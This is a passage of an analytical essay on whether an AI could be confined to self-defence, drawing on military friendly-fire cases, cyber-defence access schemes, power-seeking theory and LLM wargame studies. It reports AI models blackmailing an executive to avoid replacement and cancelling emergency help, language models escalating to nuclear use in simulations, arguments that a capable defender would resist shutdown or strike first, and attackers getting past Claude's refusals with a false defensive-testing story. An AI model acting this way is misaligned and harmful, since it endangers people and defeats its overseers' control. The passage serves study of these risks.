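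The official US inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's recorded data with what the crew remembered. The data showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Some of the crew reported it descending towards the ship, and one reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The inquiry thought that code had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left his equipment pointed there after the airliner flew on. It attributed the false reports of a descent largely to stress and to the crew unconsciously fitting the data to the attack they expected. The captain had received no answer to his radio warnings and believed a fighter was closing in, so he ordered two missiles to be fired.

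The United States maintained that the ship had acted in self-defence. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability. A machine that relied only on the recorded height and code might have spared the airliner. It would not necessarily have done better in general, because an attacker can also climb for a time and transmit a civilian code.

The crew had a recent reason to fear waiting. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American warship in the Gulf, the USS Stark, with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Stark carried a Phalanx, but its crew had not put it into automatic mode.

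### When the crew trusted the machine

Patriot batteries made the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, one shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery fired in what its crew believed was self-defence.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found several causes. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because engineers had based them on the many types in use around the world. The Tornado's IFF had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew lacked the wider information that a headquarters would have had. They had about one minute to decide, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if they had waited,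 the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Ronald Arkin's argument that a machine can risk waiting would have applied if the radar alone had been in danger, but soldiers were operating it.

About a day later, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to him and fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to another Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt, but the incident shows that two parties on the same side can each have a defensive reason to shoot.

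On 2 April a Patriot misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Scharre recounts that a commander had told a battery to bring its launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The battery was in automatic mode, so the computer fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The people supervising it could have stopped it, but they didn't realise the order would make it fire.

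The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It found that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had worked poorly, that batteries shared too little information with each other, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than the war its crews were fighting. It recommended more human oversight and control.

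### Friendly fire since 2024

In December 2024 the crew of another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, mistook a US Navy F/A-18F for a threat and shot it down as it prepared to land on its carrier. On 2 March 2026, three days into the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack and that all six aircrew survived.

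Suspicion first fell on Patriot. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* shared that suspicion and drew a lesson about AI from it. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported, citing people familiar with the incident, that a Kuwaiti fighter had probably shot down the F-15s. The military news site TWZ relayed a similar report from The Wall Street Journal and thought it fitted the damage to one of the aircraft. If that is correct, a pilot made the mistake, so the incident is poor evidence about automatic defences.

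The cause was still under investigation when these reports appeared, and no final finding seems to be public. Both types of aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, as The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) noted, so it is unclear why the Kuwaiti pilot did not recognise the Americans. A former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that even an aircraft with its transponder off is not a legitimate target unless it shows hostile intent.

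The day before, an Iranian drone had reached an American operations centre at the Kuwaiti port of Shuaiba and killed six soldiers. Within about a day, the defenders had failed to stop an enemy drone and had shot down three friendly aircraft. Lowering the threshold for firing would have made them more likely to stop the drone, but also more likely to shoot down friendly aircraft.

### Successful interceptions

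These systems have also saved many lives. The Defense Science Board credited Patriot with stopping nearly all of the nine ballistic missiles it engaged in 2003. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile from Yemen that had come within about a mile of the ship. When Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, Israel's military said it and its allies had stopped about 99 per cent of them, partly with fighter aircraft. Several ballistic missiles still reached an Israeli air base.

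Claims about interceptions need some caution, because an explosion in the sky doesn't prove that the interceptor destroyed the warhead. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush said that Patriot had stopped 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scud missiles it had engaged. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in 1992 that only about 9 per cent of engagements were supported by the strongest evidence that Patriot had destroyed a warhead. The army had not collected enough data to determine how many of the others had succeeded.

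On 25 February 1991, a Patriot missile-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to fire at a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers, because of an error in how its computer counted time. The computer counted in tenths of a second, but a tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimals. It cut the number off after 24 binary digits, which made each tenth too short by about a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours of continuous running, the error had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place. Israeli users had already noticed the drift. The army had warned crews that very long runs could cause a problem but had not said how long was too long. The corrected software reached the base the day after the attack.

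### A million tracks

Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a defence system follows a million tracks in a year, ten of them hostile, and its detector correctly classifies 99.9 per cent of hostile tracks and 99.9 per cent of harmless ones.

- Of the 10 hostile tracks, it flags 10 × 0.999, or almost exactly 10.
- Of the 999,990 harmless tracks, it wrongly flags 999,990 × 0.001, or about 1,000.

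The chance that a flagged track is hostile is therefore about 10 in 1,010, or 1 per cent. A system that fired at every alarm would hit about a hundred harmless objects for each attacker. The semi-formal rule required the probability of an attack to be at least p. If the designer set p at 0.9, an alarm from this detector alone could never justify firing. The detector would have to raise no more than about one false alarm per million tracks to reach that level.

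A second check with the same accuracy would reduce the thousand false alarms to about one and still catch nearly all the attackers, if its errors were independent of the first check's. But in war, errors often occur together. The Tornado looked like a missile in one test and gave no friendly reply in another, and the crew lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a third source of information.

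The Defense Science Board made a similar calculation for 2003. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in an area with about 60 Patriot batteries, giving the batteries potentially millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. With that many opportunities, even a very low failure rate could kill people.

The same detector's alarms are far more dependable during a heavy attack. If 100 of 200 tracks are hostile, it raises about 100 true alarms and, on average, 0.1 false alarms. This is a good reason to allow automatic fire in a large missile raid and forbid it on a quiet day with busy air traffic. The crew's expectation of an attack adds information that the detector lacks, but it can be wrong, as it was on the Vincennes.

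A real detector's accuracy depends on what it has to tell apart. A ballistic missile looks so unlike an airliner that a good system will confuse them much less than once in a thousand times, whereas a slow drone can look like a bird or a light aircraft. Hostile plans would probably be harder for an AI to detect than either, since most troop movements, network scans and angry speeches do not lead to an attack.

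### AI that finds software flaws

An interceptor's physical design makes it poorly suited to attacking a city. AI that looks for software flaws has no such limit, because defenders and attackers need to find the same flaws.

Suppose a program reserves memory for a 64-character name but never checks the length of the name it receives. A longer name overwrites memory that the program uses for something else. An AI can find this flaw by reading the code or by trying many inputs, and can then produce a name that crashes the program. The program's maintainers can use that name to confirm the flaw and add a length check, but an attacker can use it as a starting point, because a carefully chosen name may make the program run the attacker's own instructions. Getting from the crash to a working attack takes more work, which the AI can also help with.

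Even a repair can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack people who have not installed the update. Microsoft repaired a serious flaw in Windows in March 2017. The US National Security Agency had reportedly known about the flaw for years and built a tool to exploit it. Somebody stole the tool and, in April, published it. In May the WannaCry attack used it against computers without the update and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The agency also defends American systems, so it could well have been on a list of trusted defenders.

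### How developers keep such models for defenders

Developers use two main methods. One is refusal, in which they train a model to turn down requests such as breaking into a named company's network, and often run separate programs that watch for misuse. The other is vetted access, in which they check who users are and give approved ones a more capable or less restricted model. OpenAI introduced a vetted access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026.

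Whether a model refuses a request depends partly on what the user tells it. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security firm, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless separately. Claude carried out most of the operation. A model that helps everyone who claims to be a defender will help some attackers, but requiring proof would turn away many real defenders who can't provide it.

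In April 2026 Anthropic announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, but limited access to vetted organisations instead of releasing it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to find and repair flaws before attackers had models of similar ability.

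This arrangement restricts who may use the model but doesn't limit the model to defence. A partner's employee could pass a flaw to an attacker, and a thief with a partner's password could use the model. Vetting shows who somebody is and perhaps how they have behaved, but this is only indirect evidence of what they will do with a particular flaw. The head start also ends once somebody else trains and releases a comparable model.

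Finding flaws helps defenders only if somebody repairs them. Suppose, for illustration, that a model finds 5,000 flaws and its developer reports them all to the programs' maintainers. Suppose also that after six months the maintainers have repaired 200, or 4 per cent.

That would be a poor result for a project meant to put defenders ahead, but it wouldn't prove the project had failed. Maintainers need time to confirm a flaw, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. A flaw that has been reported privately but not yet fixed is less dangerous than one only an attacker knows about. But many maintainers are volunteers, and a model can send them reports much faster than they can read them.

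AI can also write fixes for software flaws. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and fixed 43 of them. Maintainers would still have to check such fixes, and users would have to install them.

### Does more investment favour attack or defence?

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied a more general version of this problem in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), asking how an attacker's chance of success changes when both sides invest more. In their simple models of invasions and of attacks on software, extra investment favours the attacker at first, then the defender once investment is high enough. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

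In an invasion, two very small armies can't do much to each other along a long border. As both grow, the attacker can concentrate its troops and break through a gap. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, further growth on both sides helps the defender.

For example, suppose a program has 10 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find any given flaw with probability q. The defender immediately repairs everything it finds. The attacker can use a flaw if it has found the flaw and the defender has not, which has probability q(1 − q). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − q(1 − q))^10.

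If both sides search badly (q = 0.01), the attacker's chance is about 9 per cent. At q = 0.5 it is about 94 per cent, because each side finds many flaws the other misses. If both sides search very well (q = 0.99), the chance falls to about 9 per cent, because the defender has removed almost everything the attacker could find.

If the defender repairs only 90 per cent of the flaws it finds, the attacker's chance of success rises from 9 to about 68 per cent when q is 0.99. If the defender repairs only 4 per cent, the attacker is almost certain to succeed. Better search can therefore help the attacker for as long as repairs lag behind. The calculation isn't a forecast for Glasswing, because repairs take time, new versions of a program bring new flaws, and the searches of two similar AI models are not independent.

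Vetted access is meant to raise the defender's q before the attacker's. That could protect a society during the dangerous middle period if the head start is long enough for people to install the repairs. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result also depends on what the two sides are fighting over. A defender can repair a known flaw in a program but can't make a city immune to every biological weapon in the same way, so abundant AI won't necessarily favour defence in the end.

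### What carries over to a general AI

None of these systems decides whether force would be self-defence. The interceptors are restricted by their narrow task. The models that find flaws are restricted by who is allowed to use them and by refusals that a plausible story can get round. These systems' record is therefore only indirect evidence about whether an AGI could follow a rule to act only in self-defence, and it doesn't prove either answer.

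An interceptor is fairly easy to test because its task is narrow. Engineers can fly thousands of drones and aircraft past a radar and count the mistakes, although tests can still miss the conditions of a real war, as they did with the Tornado and the Dhahran battery. Nobody can stage thousands of real international crises to find out how often an AGI mistakes an exercise for an invasion. An AGI's mistakes could also do more harm. An interceptor that wrongly fires can kill everyone on an aircraft, but an AGI that wrongly disabled a country's power grid or missile force could start a war.

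An AGI with the wider task would not fit the American exemption for defensive weapons either. The exemption covers local defence against objects, under an operator's supervision, and the directive excludes cyberspace capabilities. CSIS's 2026 report *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, because the decision to strike takes place there. Under that definition, an AGI that ran a country's defences would itself be an autonomous weapon, even if every interceptor it commanded was purely defensive.

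Restricting an AGI to approved users would work roughly as it does for Mythos Preview, with the same weakness that those users, or anyone who stole their access, could use it to attack. A state could still get much of the benefit it wants by having an AGI improve its interceptors and repair its software, while people decided whether to use force. But a rival would know that an AGI able to do that work could probably also design missiles and find flaws in the rival's software.

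## Would a capable defender wait to be attacked?

An interceptor can only respond to an attack, but an AGI that could find a rival's missiles, enter its networks or disable its factories could act first. Whether it did would depend largely on whether it treated "wait until attacked" as a rule or as one consideration among others.

### The arithmetic of striking first

Suppose a defending AI decides only by weighing harms. It estimates the probability that a neighbour is about to attack as p. The harm is L if it waits and is attacked, and H if it strikes when no attack was coming.

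- Waiting has an expected cost of p × L.
- Striking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × H.

Striking causes less expected harm than waiting when (1 − p)H is less than pL, where p is the probability of an attack, H is the harm from a mistaken strike and L is the harm from a successful attack. This means the AI strikes when p is greater than H/(H + L). If the two harms are equal, it strikes once an attack is more likely than not. If a successful attack would be a thousand times as bad as a mistaken strike, the threshold falls to 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent, so the AI would strike a neighbour that it considered 99.8 per cent likely to be peaceful. A thousandfold difference is plausible, because a nuclear attack on a large city could kill a million people and a mistaken strike on a missile base might kill a thousand.

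Such an AI would not be malfunctioning. In the earlier example of a million radar tracks, an alarm meant a 1 per cent chance of an attacker, which is ten times this threshold. The AI would therefore fire on every alarm, including the thousand or so false ones. This would do 1,000H of harm but prevent ten attacks that would together do 10,000H.

The calculation assumes that a strike always works, that a justified strike does no harm, and that an attack always succeeds if the AI waits. It also assumes that the AI can't gather more evidence or try something milder, and that nobody else reacts. Nearly all of these assumptions favour striking. If d is the chance that an attack succeeds when the AI waits, and f is the chance that it succeeds even after a strike, the threshold becomes H/(H + (d − f)L). With L still at 1,000H, if defences stop nine attacks in ten and a strike is certain to work,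 the threshold rises to about 1 per cent. If a strike doesn't reduce the attacker's chance of success, the AI never strikes.

The formula also treats p as fixed, but p depends on whether the neighbour fears an attack. Suppose both sides have AIs that strike first if they estimate at least a 0.1 per cent chance of being attacked. Each AI has to account for the chance that the other side is hostile and the chance that it will strike out of fear. A one-in-a-thousand chance of either is enough to start a war that neither side wanted.

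### Third parties nobody has noticed

The assumption that nobody else reacts may be wrong. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines the "Dark Forest" argument, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, that a civilisation should immediately attack any other it detects. Dam asks how well this argument holds when an agent can't be sure it knows who else is nearby.

In one example, the agent has found an aggressor that will certainly attack it in every later round. The agent has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a round in which nobody attacks. The aggressor's attacks succeed 99 per cent of the time, and the agent's strikes 90 per cent. Over three rounds, an agent that strikes is alive at the start of 2.63 rounds on average, compared with 1.91 for one that does nothing. These figures leave out unseen parties, who might punish the striker or help an agent that had held back. Dam proves that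 striking is sure to remain the better choice, whatever else the agent believes about such parties, only if the agent puts the chance of one of them acting at 44.5 per cent or less. When the agent looks two hundred rounds ahead, the limit is 3.9 per cent.

This is a good objection to the claim that striking first is simply rational, but it doesn't show that a state should always wait, because similar limits apply to every course of action. Above the limit, some beliefs favour striking and others don't, so a state that knew its enemy had no allies could still conclude that a first strike would be to its advantage.

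### Why waiting has to be a constraint

A designer could let the AI keep weighing H against L but discourage first strikes by adding a penalty to H. For the AI to wait until it was 90 per cent sure of an attack, H and the penalty together would have to be nine times L. Nobody knows in advance how large L might be, and a big enough threat would outweigh any finite penalty. If the penalty applies to first strikes by anyone, the AI also has a reason to strike one country first to stop two others from striking first.

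A constraint instead removes the option of striking first from the comparison. The AI can still weigh interceptors against warnings and shelters, but it can't consider a strike before the attack, however large L is. The semi-formal rule for self-defence works this way, because the probability of attack it requires does not fall as the stakes rise.

A constraint against acting before an attack is imminent can lead to large losses. Suppose an attack would do 1,000H of harm, and the AI is 50 per cent sure that it is coming, but it is not yet imminent. By waiting, the AI accepts an expected loss of 500H to avoid an expected harm of 0.5H. Its owner has to want this in advance, and the AI has to keep to the constraint even when it can see the likely loss. An AI that cares a great deal about the city it guards also has a reason to evade the constraint by counting ever earlier steps as the beginning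 of an attack.

### Reasons to gain power

Even a perfect ban on striking first would not determine what the AI does while it waits. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources, their own survival and protection of their goals from tampering. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that some things are useful as a means to almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained why survival is one of them in a line quoted in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022): "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

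The reasoning applies especially well to protection. An AI that guards a city can guard it better with more radars, computing power, money and knowledge of what everyone nearby is doing, and it can't guard the city at all while it is off. Suppose it lowers the yearly chance of a successful attack from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. It would calculate that being off for a year adds 0.09L of expected harm, or 90H if L is 1,000H. An AI that only weighed expected harm would be willing to do almost as much harm as ninety mistaken strikes to stay on for that year.

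*The Veto Variable* (2026) extends the point to anyone who can override an AI, since an override can stop the AI from achieving its goal, whatever it is. But the paper concedes that this establishes "an incentive, not a prediction".

### The power-seeking theorems

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2021. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. In a simplified case, suppose a machine can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the four outcomes are given random values, each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the better choice in three cases out of four. With 99 outcomes to choose from by staying on, the figure would be 99 per cent. Turner and colleagues proved that, in a wide class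 of environments, most goals make it optimal to keep options open in this way.

The proof makes substantial assumptions, namely that the machine acts optimally, moves through a limited set of situations, and maximises a running total of rewards that depend on those situations. The result also treats the machine's goal as if it were picked at random from all possible goals. Developers don't choose goals this way, and training a model on human writing and then on examples of good conduct does not give it a typical goal from that set. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whom *The Veto Variable* cites, argues that even randomly chosen desires would only bias a machine towards certain choices.

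Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate: power would help many agents achieve their goals, many agents will pursue power, and they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next. Thorstad would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. The bank example is persuasive, but the GPT-4o exchange is much weaker evidence, because a model that answers an obvious moral question well may still behave badly when it has a task, a deadline and access to someone's email.

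*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends a limited version of the convergence thesis. The thesis's predictions are limited because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which is useful for almost any goal. It is therefore least predictive for a missile-defence program with no room to expand, and most predictive for an AI meant to protect everyone from everything.

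The dispute about random goals matters less for a defender, because people know its goal and can see that power would help achieve it. It is unclear whether the defender also cares about the things that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank.

### Why waiting might fail

Waiting is also risky in practice, because the defender may lose. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argued that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop badly behaved ones. One reason is that attack can be easier than defence. An attacker may need only one new virus or one gap in a power grid's security, while the defender has to guard against every virus and gap. Another reason is that people would not fully trust even a good AGI, and would limit its permissions and resources.

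Suppose a good AGI concludes that a rogue system is copying itself on to thousands of private computers. To remove it, the good AGI would have to enter those computers too, which is generally illegal without the owners' consent. It could ask a government for authority, but the rogue system would keep copying itself while the good AGI waited. Officials also might not be able to check the good AGI's evidence, and a rogue AGI that wanted access to the same computers could make the same request.

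The surest protection against rogue AGIs would be to prevent them from existing, which means acting before any has attacked. Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. He saw only extreme options: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that do not accept correction from people, or building a vast defence system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe. He thought people were unlikely to carry out any of them.

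The argument depends on how effective attack is compared with defence, which differs between fields such as software and biological weapons. It also depends on the number of good AGIs and their head start, since a large group might catch one stray system while it is still weak. But if Byrnes is right about even one deadly field, a defence-only AI leaves its owner seriously exposed there, and the owner will be tempted to loosen the rule.

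### The AI Nanny and the decisive act

Ben Goertzel (2011) had already proposed a far less restrained AI in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*. It would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would protect humanity from dangerous technology while people worked out how to create something better, and would hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also have to listen to thoughtful people who suggested that it was misinterpreting its goals.

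Another of the Nanny's goals would be to prevent the development of technologies that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals, so prevention would be a routine part of its work. A rival AI would be such a technology. On a plain reading, a new method of switching the Nanny off would be one too.

To the objection that Omohundro's reasoning would make the Nanny greedy for power, Goertzel replied that the reasoning mainly applies to an AI competing with others of similar strength, whereas the Nanny would have no equals. This doesn't answer the coffee argument, which applies even without competitors, as long as somebody can turn the machine off. Goertzel called stating the Nanny's goals precisely a tough problem without a perfect solution. He argued for the Nanny because the alternatives looked worse, though he admitted that part of him rebelled against the idea.

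Other people have hoped for a single act that stops all rival projects at once, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call a pivotal act. In 2022, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips developers use to train AI. He offered it to show how much power such an act would take, not as a plan.

One advantage of a decisive act over a Nanny is that the AI has to behave well at one task for a short time, rather than at everything for two centuries. But it would be a first strike on people who had not attacked anyone, some of them in countries with nuclear weapons. A rival who expected it would have a strong reason to attack first. Factories could also make new chips, so somebody would have to keep watch afterwards, and the decisive act would gradually turn into a Nanny. A defence-only AI would have to refuse to take part at any stage. A developer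 who accepts Byrnes's argument therefore has to give up either the defence-only rule or the hope that one such AI can keep the world safe.

### A defensive trigger does not aim the weapon

A rule about when an AI may use force does not control what happens once it uses force. The forum post *Poorly-Aimed Death Rays* illustrates this with a story about engineers who have to fire a planet-destroying beam from a cavern, through a narrow tunnel, at Jupiter. At lower power, they learn to predict the beam's direction with 97 per cent confidence. At full power, the remaining error makes the beam graze the tunnel wall and destroy the Earth. They try shielding, a cut-off switch and a narrower beam, but the Earth is destroyed each time. They also exorcise the crystal that produces the beam, which doesn't help because the crystal was never malicious.

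A defensive trigger would be one more item on this list. The engineers could make the beam fire only after Jupiter had attacked, and it would still hit the wall. Likewise, an AI that was right to respond to a cyber attack could shut down hospitals in a dozen neutral countries without wanting to hurt anyone, because it was optimising for an end to the attack.

The story assumes that the slightest miss kills everyone, which is the point in dispute, and its author acknowledges that the story doesn't prove the analogy valid. One commenter objected that people could use an AI without a will of its own slowly, with breakpoints and models of its likely effects. That is sensible advice for most engineering, but it is hardest to follow in defence, where the AI may have only minutes to act and its strongest measures may never have been tested realistically.

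### Hardening and deterrence

Hardening means making attacks less likely to succeed, for example with interceptors, repaired software, spare transformers and stocks of vaccine. It lowers d in the formula above, so a first strike gains less, and it threatens nobody directly. But the defences have to be extremely good before an AI that weighs expected harms would hold off from striking first. If L is 1,000H and a first strike always works, the AI would wait until it was 90 per cent sure it would be attacked only if its defences stopped all but about one attack in 9,000. Hardening is therefore better used to reduce the harm of keeping to a constraint than to replace the constraint.

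Deterrence lowers p by persuading a rival that an attack would fail or that punishment would follow. A defence-only AI can help make attacks fail, but it can't threaten much punishment, because reprisals are unlawful. Its owner would have to give up deterrence by punishment or leave it to other weapons. Deterrence also does little against an attacker whom nobody can identify, or a rogue AI with nothing to lose.

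### Limited impact and accepting shutdown

Some researchers want to penalise an AI for large changes to the world, whatever its goal. Turner, for instance, proposed penalising actions that greatly change the AI's ability to achieve a range of other goals, which would discourage it from hoarding resources. For a defender, the difficulty is choosing what to compare the world with. If the designer compares it with what would have happened had the AI done nothing, letting a missile destroy a city incurs no penalty, while stopping it counts as a huge change. If the designer compares it with the world as it was yesterday, the AI has a reason to prevent every large change, including a rival's peaceful progress. Such a penalty suits an AI that advises people or repairs software better than one that has to stop a war.

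An AI that accepted shutdown would let people correct many other mistakes. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that an AI can have a reason to accept shutdown if it is unsure what people want and treats their decision as evidence. Suppose the AI thinks a planned action has a 60 per cent chance of being good, worth +10, and a 40 per cent chance of being bad, worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the AI instead lets a perfectly informed operator stop it, the action goes ahead only if it is good, which is worth 6 on average.

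Real operators make mistakes. If the operator judges correctly with probability r, letting the operator decide is worth 6r − 4(1 − r), or 10r − 4. This is more than 2 only when r is above 0.6. An AI that considers itself much wiser than its operator would therefore ignore the off switch, and a superintelligence might be right about that. Willingness to be switched off has the same weakness as willingness to wait. If it depends on the AI weighing expected outcomes, it disappears when the AI is confident enough, so designers who want to rely on it have to make it a constraint.

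No theorem rules out such constraints. Today's language models have learned habits of caution, obedience and rule-following along with whatever goals they have, so they don't act purely by weighing consequences. Experiments are needed to find out how well those habits hold up under pressure.

### Language models in simulated crises

Early results were poor. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, now several generations old, play the leaders of eight invented countries. Each day the models chose actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, although peaceful actions were more common.

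In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The program sometimes randomly replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

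At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents pushed an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's highest level of escalation was typically 175 on a scale of 1,000, and it lost every game against the other models. When it faced defeat by a fixed turn, that level was typically 900, and it won three-quarters of its games.

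In every game about a rising and a declining power, Payne found models arguing for prevention, meaning that they should act before the balance shifted. But the scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. The games also had winners, and the leaders had assigned personality traits such as a taste for risk. The results are good evidence that a model can look restrained in one setting and not in another, but they provide little evidence of how often any model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government.

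*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game that approximates the calculation of whether to strike first. In each round, two players choose to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The best result for a player is to attack a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual peace, then mutual attack. The worst is to do nothing and be attacked. Chupilkin ran 320 games with four models, changing one feature of the game at a time.

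| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can exchange messages | 42.5% |

In the basic version of the game, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first round, before either player had done anything suspicious. One GPT-5 player reasoned that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked in that version, but attacked in every game once it knew the number of rounds. The game rewards unprovoked aggression, so it doesn't test whether a model would follow a rule against it. But it shows that models with the same incentives can behave very differently, and that one extra piece of information can lead a previously restrained model to attack.

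*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for advice instead of making them compete. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about crises in which a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. Each model answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. When the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

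GPT-5.2 was tested in both this study and Payne's, and looks far more cautious here. Part of the difference arises because Payne recorded whether a model crossed a line at any time in a long game, while Jensen and colleagues scored single answers. Competition and deadlines probably explain much of the rest. Individual models gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and for 24 per cent they recommended a nuclear option on some occasions and a non-nuclear one on others. This inconsistency alone would disqualify these models from deciding when a rule of self-defence permits force.

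Role-play of this kind can show which arguments and changes in situation alter a model's choices, but not how often the model would start real wars. The models were trained on many thrillers and wargame reports, and they may simply be continuing the story. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part once the question was a move in an academic game. But a military AI would also receive its picture of the world as words and numbers, and an enemy or a careless officer could tell it that a real crisis was an exercise.

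### Models that face replacement

Other experiments test whether models resist their operators. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers by having them manage a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the model was instructed to serve American interests. It then read that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon with a system that had different goals, and that this executive was having an affair.

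Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. When the replacement had the same goals and the model had no special instructions, Claude Opus 4 still did so in 86 per cent of runs, but GPT-4.1 never did. No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals. Safety instructions, including an explicit one not to use personal affairs as leverage, cut Claude Opus 4's rate from 96 to 37 per cent, which is still too high for instructions meant to act as a constraint.

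A more contrived scenario is closer to the problem of a defence-only AI. The executive was trapped in a room with dangerously little oxygen, and the model could cancel the call to the emergency services. Seven of the ten models reported cancelled it more than half the time. In one run, GPT-4.5 argued that the executive was harming American interests by replacing the model, and so treated its own operator as a threat to what it was protecting.

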